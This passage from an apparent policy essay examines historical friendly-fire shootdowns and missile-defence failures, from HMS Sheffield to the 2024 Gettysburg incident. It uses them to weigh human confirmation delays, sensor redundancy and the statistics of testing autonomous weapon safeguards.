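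An attempt at confirmation made things worse. Staff on the carrier Invincible, who coordinated the fleet's air defence, also had the jets on radar and sent fighters to look. The fighters found nothing, so the staff declared the contacts false and did not raise the alert. But the jets climbed into radar view only briefly, so failing to find them afterwards was poor evidence that they had never been there. The fighters' report should have counted as an abstention, like a camera's report in fog.

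The British government released the inquiry's findings on the loss of HMS Sheffield in 2006 with passages removed, partly to protect military capability, according to MercoPress' *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public* (2006). A copy with the fleet commander's conclusions, listed among the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands* papers, stayed classified until September 2017. Ash's *HMS Sheffield Tragedy* reports that the inquiry found the ship "not fully prepared". It blamed both the failure to respond to Glasgow's warning and the ship's equipment. Sheffield had no jammer and no close-in gun, and the radar that guided its missiles was slow to find a target.

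A faster decision to shoot might therefore not have saved the ship. Chaff had a better chance of saving it and required far less certainty. If the alarm is false, chaff kills nobody, so C_w and the threshold for firing chaff are both close to zero.

### USS Stark: eleven minutes of tracking

Five years later the US frigate Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. A US surveillance aircraft warned its crew of an Iraqi jet more than an hour before the attack. The U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report* reconstructs the last minutes of 17 May 1987:

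| Minutes before the first hit | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Stark's radar picks up the jet 70 nautical miles (130 km) away |
| 7 | The jet's radar locks on to Stark for several seconds |
| 6 | A radar operator asks to send a radio warning; the officer in charge answers, "No, wait" |
| 4 | The jet turns towards Stark, and the watch misses the turn |
| 2 | The jet launches its first Exocet from 22.5 nautical miles (42 km) |
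| 1 | Stark sends its first radio challenge |

A second missile hit up to half a minute after the first, and 37 sailors died. According to a partly censored copy of the Navy's 1987 inquiry (U.S. Navy, 2018), Stark fired no weapons and used no countermeasures. The weapons control officer's post was empty when the jet began its attack run, and the crew armed the chaff launchers only seconds before the first hit. The investigators had to reconcile clocks on different ships, so some of the times could be off by a minute.

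The officer in charge had reasons to doubt that the jet was a threat. Iraq was almost an ally, and its air force had flown 330 similar missions in nine months without attacking an American warship. The Navy punished the two officers it held responsible, but the admiral deciding the case listed among the mitigating factors that the attack came from a source "considered not likely" to be hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The crew had correctly identified the jet as Iraqi, but they could not tell from that what its pilot would do. Iraq later apologised and said the pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian tanker.

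Commanders in the Gulf also worried about shooting down a civilian aircraft by mistake. According to Time, Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, said that an American warship had once nearly shot down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims, and that the episode was drilled into every US naval commander in the Gulf.

An attack was unlikely when the jet first appeared, which was a good reason to hold fire but not to stay silent. Three days earlier an Iraqi jet had approached another American ship, the destroyer Coontz. The destroyer's crew asked the pilot to identify himself when he was 39 miles away. They also turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards them. Nobody can know whether these steps influenced him, but they had almost no downside and would have saved time if he had attacked.

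Brindel said in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that the Navy's inquiry blamed his leadership and concluded that the ship's systems, properly used, could have prevented the first hit. Brindel may be partly right, because it is unclear whether the sensors ever registered the missiles themselves. But the crew had tracked the jet for eleven minutes, so the inquiry better explains why the ship was unready.

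False alarms also contributed. One operator had switched off the audible warning of an incoming missile because, he said, it went off too easily. He might have left it on if the system had given fewer false alarms.

The time needed to ready a weapon also counts towards the delay. Stark carried a Phalanx gun. A Navy spokesman quoted in a 1987 newspaper report, archived in New Zealand's Papers Past, said a Phalanx could fire within five seconds if it was energised but needed five to six minutes if it was off. The jet turned towards Stark four minutes before the first hit, so a gun switched on at that point would not have been ready in time. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, the gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship, though the missiles may have approached along the edge of its blind zone.

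On both Sheffield and Stark, the crew lost minutes before anyone had to decide whether to fire. The two cases are therefore weak evidence against a five-second veto and better evidence for automatic defences, which don't need a crew to believe it is under attack.

Prepared crews can defend themselves quickly. In October 2016 Houthi forces in Yemen fired cruise missiles at three US ships in the Red Sea, but no one was hurt and no ship was damaged. Miller (2017), in *There Are No Benign Operations*, calls such an outcome the exception for ships attacked in peacetime.

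### Should urgent self-defence be exempt?

ARI exempts incoming munitions from its five-second minimum on the grounds that the time available is "a function of physics, not doctrine", and that the target is a projectile already in flight. This argument is hard to rebut for an anti-tank rocket, because any delay long enough for a person to use would guarantee a hit on the vehicle, and the rocket has nobody on board.

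Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, finds no legal ground for ruling autonomous weapons out of self-defence in advance. In her view, whether their use is lawful depends on how people programmed the weapon and whether they switched it on in suitable circumstances. She objects to using them for anticipatory strikes, where a state attacks before it has been attacked, because the legal concept is vague and the weapons are unpredictable. Her subject is a state's right to use force, which is wider than a ship's defence against one missile. The distinction between responding to an attack and anticipating one is still useful here, because a missile in flight is much clearer evidence of an attack than a jet that might launch one.

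An exemption that covers a whole defensive weapon system would cover its shots at aircraft and boats, including civilian and friendly ones, as well as at projectiles. Kleczkowska's own list of targets for existing automatic defences includes aircraft and high-speed boats alongside rockets and mortar rounds. Airliners cross defended airspace, fishing boats pass warships, and friendly pilots have to fly through the defended zone to get home. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter while its strike group was under constant threat from missiles and drones. Navy officials judged the incident preventable despite that pressure, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

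An exemption could instead depend on the target and the time left. The system would be allowed to fire at once only if the object moves in a way that no crewed vehicle can and waiting would make the shot impossible. In the ship example, even the 900-metre-per-second missile leaves 17 seconds, so exempting every incoming missile would rule out a veto that the ship sometimes has time for.

Supporters of a broad exemption can reply that such a rule works only when missiles come one at a time. Watts cites reports that a Phalanx can track up to six targets at once, and no supervisor could examine six missiles in 17 seconds. ARI itself puts the supervisory windows of fast systems such as Aegis and Patriot in the "low single-digit seconds", so its five seconds would be longer than their operators have now. The supporters are probably right about mass attacks, and the decision then has to come earlier,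 when a commander chooses whether to switch on automatic fire and against what.

That earlier decision also needs limits. If a commander leaves automatic fire on for weeks because an attack might come at any time, the exemption covers every aircraft that passes during that time.

### Ways to gain time

*Earlier sensing* adds the most time. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres can detect the sea-skimming missile from 400 kilometres. That would extend the 17 seconds available to about seven minutes, if the missile has that far to fly and the radar can pick it out against the waves. The ship also needs a working link to the aircraft and a crew that acts on its reports. Stark's crew had an hour's warning and did little with it. A smaller change, raising the ship's own radar from 20 to 30 metres, adds 4.6 seconds against the fast missile, which is almost enough for a five-second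 veto.

A *last layer of defence* lets the crew fire later. If a gun can stop the fast missile at 1 kilometre with shells that take a second to reach it, the time budget grows from 17 to about 29 seconds. But debris from a missile destroyed that close may still hit the ship, and if the gun misses, there is no time to try anything else.

*Keep-out zones* reduce the number of innocent aircraft that the crew has to judge. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 passing aircraft were attackers, and a single sensor's alarm was right 9 percent of the time. If an announced zone keeps away nine tenths of the harmless aircraft, that figure rises to 49 percent. An airliner that strays in is then in more danger than before, because the crew expects anyone inside to be hostile. A zone also has to be larger than the range of the weapons it guards against. The Navy's inquiry gives the Exocet a nominal range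 of 38 nautical miles (70 kilometres), and a zone that size would close most straits to traffic.

Warnings work best when they start early. Stark's radar operator wanted to radio the jet six minutes before the hit, but the first call went out only one minute before it. According to the Naval Institute account, a fighter pilot who missed the call could not have ignored Stark's fire-control radar locking on to him. Airliners have no equipment to detect a radar lock, so warning them depends on the radio call.

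The crew can also program the weapon to *engage only objects that behave like projectiles*. An unnamed source in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that operators could set a Phalanx to look only for something "moving at the speed of a rocket". No airliner flies at 900 metres per second, so a minimum speed can separate airliners from the fast missile. This works less well for slower missiles. The first Exocet covered 42 kilometres in about two minutes, or roughly 350 metres per second, and a fighter can fly that fast. Checking height as well helps to rule out airliners, which don't cruise 5 metres above the waves, but a fighter may fly almost that low.

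Relying on such a profile can still lead to mistakes, as when a Patriot battery mistook a Tornado for a missile. The profile also fails for attack drones, which can fly as slowly as a light aircraft or a helicopter. But there is usually time for a camera and a person to check a slow drone, unless many arrive at once.

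## What do past wrong shootings and false alarms show?

In most of the mistaken shootdowns that investigators have explained, someone already had information that could have saved the aircraft, but it did not reach the person or computer that decided to fire. False nuclear alarms in the United States ended harmlessly because staff could check the sensors directly and had a few minutes to do so.

### Iran Air 655

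On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport with both civilian and military traffic. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* describes 3 minutes and 45 seconds in which one team in the ship's command centre was busy trying to sink the boats.

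The ship's radar tracked the airliner correctly. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily on an almost constant heading and continuously sending a code in Mode III, the identification channel that civilian aircraft use. But people in the command centre reported a code in Mode II, a military channel, and linked it to Iranian F-14s.

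According to Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, the false code likely appeared because an operator had pointed the ship's IFF interrogator at the airport and left it set to that distance for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, so the second source seemed to confirm a fighter only because it was measuring a different aircraft.

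Crew members also called out that the aircraft was descending, while the ship's own data showed it climbing. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack might have distorted how they read the data. An unproven theory that gained attention after the inquiry attributes the error to track numbers. The airliner briefly had two, and when the computers dropped one, they reassigned it to an American jet that was descending far away. If the captain asked about the old number, he would have received accurate data about the jet instead of the airliner.

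The crew of the nearby frigate Sides tracked the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired, but their assessment did not reach Vincennes in time.

The captain, Will Rogers, first meant to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) away, but he waited until it was about half as far. While he waited, he received more reports that the aircraft was descending. He also had the ship call it by radio on military and civilian frequencies. The airliner had no receiver for the military frequency, and its pilots may not have realised that the civilian-frequency calls to an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" were meant for them.

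According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to show that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight. Rogers was therefore presuming an unknown aircraft hostile until something cleared it. Fourteen months earlier, the crew of the Stark had presumed that an aircraft was not hostile, and 37 sailors died.

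Crowe's first account of the shooting was wrong on several major points, and the errors made the airliner look more like an attacker. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he said the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying at 400 to 475.

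### The Tornado and the minute available

The best official evidence that a delay can prevent a wrong engagement comes from the British inquiry into the Tornado that a US Patriot battery shot down in March 2003. The Ministry of Defence published the findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters. The battery therefore appeared to be the target, and its rules allowed it to fire in self-defence. The jet fitted the computer's criteria for such a missile as it descended towards its airfield in Kuwait. Those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

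The lack of an IFF reply was one of those criteria. The battery sent a query, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew didn't know about. The battery also had no codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and the inquiry counted this as a contributing factor. But the inquiry also thought the transponder had most likely lost power. If all its modes shared that power supply, a Mode 1 query would have gone unanswered too.

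The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They didn't wait, because the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had complied with their rules of engagement.

The inquiry's conclusion about delay is a plausible judgement, but nobody can rerun the engagement to test it. A jet coming in to land has to level off, while a missile diving at a radar keeps diving, so a second look would have given the crew new information. Waiting would have endangered the battery if the object had been a real missile, so the crew could have used only part of the minute.

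A second source of information might also have saved the jet. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only contact with headquarters was a radio relay through another battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

The remedies included an IFF check by radio after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These are sensible because they reveal the hidden fault to the pilot, who can then follow the procedures for returning without a working transponder.

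### The launchers on standby

On 2 April 2003, less than two weeks after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). This time the battery had a safeguard meant to prevent an unintended launch.

John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, discusses the shooting in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In outline, it went like this:

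1. The battery's computer was in automatic mode, in which it fires at anything it classifies as a ballistic missile unless a person stops it. The crew kept the launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave them.
2. An apparent ballistic missile showed up on the radar.
3. A commander ordered the launchers to "ready", so that the battery would be able to fire if necessary.
4. The computer was still in automatic mode and still had a target that met its criteria. Once the launchers were ready, it fired.

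Nobody had given an order to fire. The commander gave the order to get ready in order to prepare for a decision, but it removed the only thing preventing the shot.

Standby prevented firing while it lasted, but it blocked only the launchers. The computer kept classifying targets and would fire at the first opportunity, so the default was still to fire. Standby ended before anyone had judged whether the target was real.

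A safer design would cancel any pending engagement whenever the launchers return to ready and require a new approval. Alternatively, the crew could first take the computer out of automatic mode, so that "ready" would mean what the commander thought it meant. Either change would delay the response to a real ballistic missile by a few seconds. In both cases, engineers have to test the change from one mode to another as well as each mode by itself. Testing only the individual modes would have missed the problem, because launchers on standby would not have fired and the computer in automatic mode would have fired as designed.

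Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) attributes the missile track to interference between Patriot radars operating close together. If he is right, a second Patriot would have been a poor check, because the same interference could reach both. An infrared satellite would have been a far more independent check.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a review of Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system was largely automatic, that crews learned to trust the software, and that IFF performed poorly. It recommended, among other things, giving operators more control. The designers had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, and the review counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles.

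Those figures show how the base rate affects a system that rarely errs. Two wrong shootings in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but there were only nine correct engagements, so 18 percent of the targets were friendly. This understates how often the software misclassified aircraft, since crews stopped some engagements. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reports that Patriots nearly shot down another F-18.

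### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, and its air defence crews were expecting a counterattack.

In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's accident investigators traced the error to a mobile missile launcher whose crew had moved it and failed to realign it with north. The radar measured the airliner's distance, height and speed correctly, but its direction was wrong by 107 degrees. For an aircraft 10 kilometres away, that error shifts the position by about 16 kilometres. An airliner on a normal departure route therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from a direction where the operator expected no airliner.

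According to the same report, the operator tried to tell his command centre about the target, but the message did not get through. His orders were to hold fire unless the centre approved. He fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and launched a second missile about half a minute later. A Guards commander said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and believed he had ten seconds to decide.

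The orders put a human in the loop and set the timeout default to "hold". But the operator was able to fire without approval, and when no answer came he took the silence as a reason to act. A default that exists only in the orders works only if the operator follows them. The manufacturer could have built a lock that opens only on a signal from the command centre, but a broken link would then also disarm the launcher during a real attack.

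Better information was easy to get. Air traffic control had cleared the flight, and the airliner's transponder was broadcasting its position, which public flight-tracking websites were receiving. Comparing that position with the launcher's display would have revealed the 107-degree error. But another radar on the same vehicle, aligned with the same reference, would have had the same error.

Most of these details come from Iran, whose military controlled the evidence. A forensic team appointed by the Canadian government concluded in 2021 that the shooting was not premeditated and that the operator had probably acted on his own. The team also called Iran's account incomplete and blamed Iranian authorities for leaving the airspace open.

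### The Gettysburg and its missing friends

Late on 21 December 2024 (Navy operational time), the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis in Yemen. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

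The ship had at least four ways to recognise its own aircraft. The investigation found problems with every one of them, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) report:

| Source | Its condition that night |
|---|---|
| The ship's main radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the shots, so that a helicopter could land |
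| IFF | Failing on and off for weeks; the crew on watch did not know it was not working |
| Link 16, a network through which ships and jets share their positions | Degraded, and out completely for about three hours that evening |
| A radar aircraft overhead | Trouble with its radar |

People on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The computer display labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". According to Air Force Times, the investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

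Because of the false belief, the crew treated the lack of a response from a broken IFF as evidence that the aircraft was not friendly. They thought checks with several systems had found no friendly aircraft, so they were not knowingly ignoring a contradiction between their sensors.

A second ship might not have corrected the mistake. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers. If so, another warship with the same software could have missed the same replies and also reported seeing no friendly aircraft. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' Aegis system.

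The events after the first launch show how hard it can be to use a veto. At 11:25 p.m. a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed signs of friendly aircraft on a track that others had labelled a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's watch officer did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, the ship's crew ignored or didn't hear calls to stop. The ship had also targeted a third jet, but did not fire on it.

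The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an immediate cease-fire order could have stopped the second. If the crew had paused to see what the first missile hit, the radio call might have arrived in time. But a crew that believes several missiles are incoming has a strong reason not to pause.

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they judged wrong given everything the ship could have known. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of its group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. The Navy's short summary in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) lists poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and weak cohesion.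 It leaves out the broken equipment, so someone who read only the summary would think the failure was purely human.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

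The statement did not specify whether the shots came from the ground or from another aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* and a Wall Street Journal report both cite unnamed people familiar with the case who said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, but this remains unconfirmed. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* said it could not confirm the Journal's account. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still gives only CENTCOM's report of friendly fire, and no inquiry result appears to be public.

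Nobody outside the investigation can therefore say what the sensors showed, whether they disagreed or how long the shooter had. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF, but it isn't clear whether the American jets had theirs switched on.

A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should query the other aircraft's IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, go close enough to look. Even then, he said, a silent aircraft that is merely flying along has shown no hostile intent. Because the crews survived, he guessed that heat-seeking missiles had hit the jets from behind. If he and the unnamed sources are right, the shooter was probably close enough to have looked, and a single stray reading is unlikely to explain three shootdowns in a row, though these conclusions depend on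 several uncertain assumptions.

Early reports deserve caution, as Crowe's first account of the Iran Air shooting did. Another example is *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026), which attributes the crash of an F-16 off Oman on 4 December 2026 to another American fighter, citing people familiar with the first review.

### Alarms that checking stopped

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Staff contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected a launch, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. The attack on the screens came from a training scenario that someone had fed into the live computer.

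The screens at NORAD, the bomber command and the Pentagon had all agreed because they took their data from that computer, so they were not three independent confirmations. The staff found the error by checking the instruments that would have detected real missiles.

A different fault caused false alarms on 3 and 6 June 1980, as Borning explains in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). NORAD's computer constantly sent test messages to keep the communication lines busy. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed nothing. The numbers also changed in ways that made no sense and differed between command posts, and this disagreement was a sign that the warning was false. NORAD later changed the test messages so that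 they no longer resembled an attack warning.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. The satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more, and Petrov had no second sensor that could check the warning. Real missiles would still have been below the horizon for Soviet ground radars, so the lack of a radar detection neither confirmed nor refuted the warning. Waiting until the radars could detect missiles would have used up much of the time his leaders had to respond.

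Petrov reported a false alarm within minutes. He later said that he had doubted the new satellite system and that an American first strike would not have started with only five missiles. Such a small number can be strong evidence of a false alarm. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a real attack and a false alarm are equally likely before he considers the number. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few, the odds of an attack fall to 1 to 50, or about 2 percent. Petrov himself recalled feeling that the chances were about fifty-fifty.

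The radars eventually found nothing, and investigators attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The story rests largely on interviews Petrov gave years later. He was reporting a warning, not deciding whether to launch. His reasoning would also have failed against a small accidental launch, which would look the same as the false alarm he described. But his reasoning added evidence that repeated satellite readings could not have supplied, since each new reading of the same clouds would have shown another missile.

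### What the public record leaves out

Suppose a navy requires confirmation before firing in 1,000 encounters with unidentified aircraft. The rule prevents 20 of 22 wrong shootings, or 91 percent, but lets 1 attacker through. The public record would then contain the two wrong shootings and the attacker that got through, but perhaps nothing about the 20 aircraft that were spared, so a reader might see only the rule's failures.

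Prevented errors usually become public by accident. The Register quotes someone who was with a Patriot crew in 2003 when a technician from Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, burst in and shouted, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The third Super Hornet that the Gettysburg targeted appears in an official report only because of what happened to the first two.

The nuclear warning system is a partial exception, because its staff logged their alarms. In a 1980 Senate report, Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart counted roughly 150 false indications in 18 months that were serious enough to need evaluation. Only a handful led to a higher alert. Someone who knew only the famous cases of 1979 and 1980 would greatly underestimate how often the sensors were wrong and how often checking caught the error.

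Cases where waiting led to deaths are also hard to find. The accounts of Sheffield and Stark are unusually detailed, and even in those cases the crews' failure to prepare mattered more than any rule that made them hold fire. When an attack succeeds, investigators tend to ask why nobody detected it or why the shelter was weak, and they may never consider whether a confirmation rule delayed firing by a few seconds. The military also has good reason to keep such a finding secret, because an enemy could use it to learn how long the defenders wait before firing.

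On 1 March 2026, the day before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait about 20 minutes after loudspeakers had announced an "all clear". According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the Associated Press obtained the Army's report nine months later, with more than 50 of its nearly 400 pages blanked out. According to the readable parts, radar never detected the drone. Nothing in the account suggests that confirmation or delayed firing caused the defenders to miss it. Kuwaiti forces had just seen an attack get through and had reason to fear holding fire, which may have influenced the next day's mistake, but no published evidence shows that it did.

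The inquiries that do exist have their own biases. Investigators know which aircraft was harmless, so the clues look clearer to them than they did to the crew. Armed forces also mostly investigate themselves. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) opens with the defence secretary approving the findings and withdrawing an administrative censure. Such findings can still be right. The Iran Air report contradicted the Pentagon's first account on embarrassing points, and the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown faulted both the American battery and the British jet's equipment.

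### Would another sensor or more time have helped?

The answers in this table are judgements, because no one can rerun a shooting with one thing changed. "Second sensor" means a working, independent source whose result reaches the person or computer deciding to fire. "More time" means a longer wait with the same sources and rules.

| Case | Second sensor alone | More time alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
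| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably |
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably | Probably | Very probably |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| PS752, 2020 | Probably | Perhaps | Very probably |
| Gettysburg, first jet, 2024 | Probably | Perhaps | Probably |
| Gettysburg, second jet, 2024 | Probably | Probably | Very probably |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
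| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Staff had this, and it worked | Staff had a few minutes, which were enough | Both were available |
| Petrov, 1983 | Would have refuted the alarm, but was not yet possible | Would have let the radars answer | Would have settled the matter |

The Iran Air case is the hardest to judge. The ship already had correct data and a captain who waited, so the crew might have misreported one more correct reading too. A sighting by a fighter pilot who had flown close enough to see an Airbus would have been much harder to misreport. For the Navy F/A-18, more time is marked "probably not" because the computer would have fired at the end of any wait unless someone intervened. If the default had been to hold fire, the same wait might well have saved the pilot.

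The legal minimum of five seconds proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would not have lengthened the decisions in three of these cases. The Vincennes crew had minutes, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, and the Iranian operator used most of a minute before he fired. The minimum could most clearly have affected the shooting of the Navy F/A-18, where the computer fired as soon as the launchers were ready, but only if the law had also required the computer to hold fire until a person approved.

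## What can testing prove about these safeguards?

Testing can show that a confirmation rule raises false alarms for fewer than one in 10,000 harmless aircraft, but this takes tens of thousands of trials with all the sensors running together. Trials with real aircraft can't establish much lower rates in a reasonable time. A mathematical proof can show that a weapon's computer always follows its firing rule, but not that the sensor readings are correct.

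### How many clean trials it takes

If a system makes no error in n independent trials, and n is above 30, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

The rule follows from the probability that a system with error rate p gets through n trials without an error, which is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This probability falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so a system with an error rate above 3/n would probably have made at least one error. The last column of the table assumes that the warship meets 100 harmless aircraft a week.

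| Claimed false-alarm rate | Clean trials needed | Time for one ship |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 weeks |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Almost 6 years |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | About 575 years |

Ten ships could complete the second test in seven months, but no navy could complete the third. A system with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the claim, would still have a 26 percent chance of failing the second test by raising at least one false alarm in 30,000 trials. If it raised exactly one false alarm, the testers would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

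The trials also have to be independent. A hundred radar scans of one airliner are closer to one trial than to a hundred. The trials must also include the same mix of situations the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that engineers have no method for calculating a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Thirty thousand trials without an error off a quiet coast therefore don't establish the error rate in a crowded strait.

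### The shortcut of testing each sensor alone

A manufacturer could try to get by with 600 trials instead of 30,000 by testing the sensors separately. It tests the radar on 300 harmless aircraft and the camera on another 300, gets no false alarms, and concludes that each sensor's false-alarm rate is below 1 percent. It then multiplies the two rates and claims that both sensors will be wrong together less than once in 10,000 times.

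Multiplying the two sensors' false-alarm rates is valid only if their errors are independent. The manufacturer can't tell from the separate tests whether they are, because the two sensors were never tested on the same aircraft. If the correlation between their false alarms is 0.1, the joint rate is about 1 in 920.

Butler and Finelli show in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much can depend on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose three versions of a program run once a second and vote, and each version fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the vote has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing during an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent, given the same test results.

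Joint trials can expose a strong correlation fairly quickly. If both sensors watch the same 2,750 harmless aircraft and their correlation is 0.1, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one joint false alarm, whereas independent sensors would probably produce none. But a clean result from 2,750 aircraft supports only the claim that the joint false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 900. Showing that the rate is as low as multiplying the sensors' individual false-alarm rates suggests takes far longer.

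Testers can save some labour by checking the camera's results only for the radar's false alarms. If the radar wrongly flags 300 out of 30,000 aircraft and the camera clears all 300, the rate at which both sensors wrongly flag the same aircraft is below about 1 in 10,000, and nobody has to review the camera's pictures of the other 29,700. The ship still has to encounter all 30,000 aircraft with both sensors recording.

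### Failures too rare to test for

Butler and Finelli wrote about aircraft controls, where designers may accept a failure probability of only one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a test of one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure, and a test of 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years.

A long test without joint failures can mislead. Suppose each of several programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure. If they then assumed the programs failed independently, they would estimate one joint failure in roughly 10 billion hours, which is about a thousand times too optimistic.

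Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as the common ones disappear. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system that engineers repaired during testing. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes.

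Weapons rarely have to meet such extreme safety targets. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because defending against the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, while protecting against faults favours simple designs. Testing might be able to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for a ship's confirmation rule, though it would take a lot of it.

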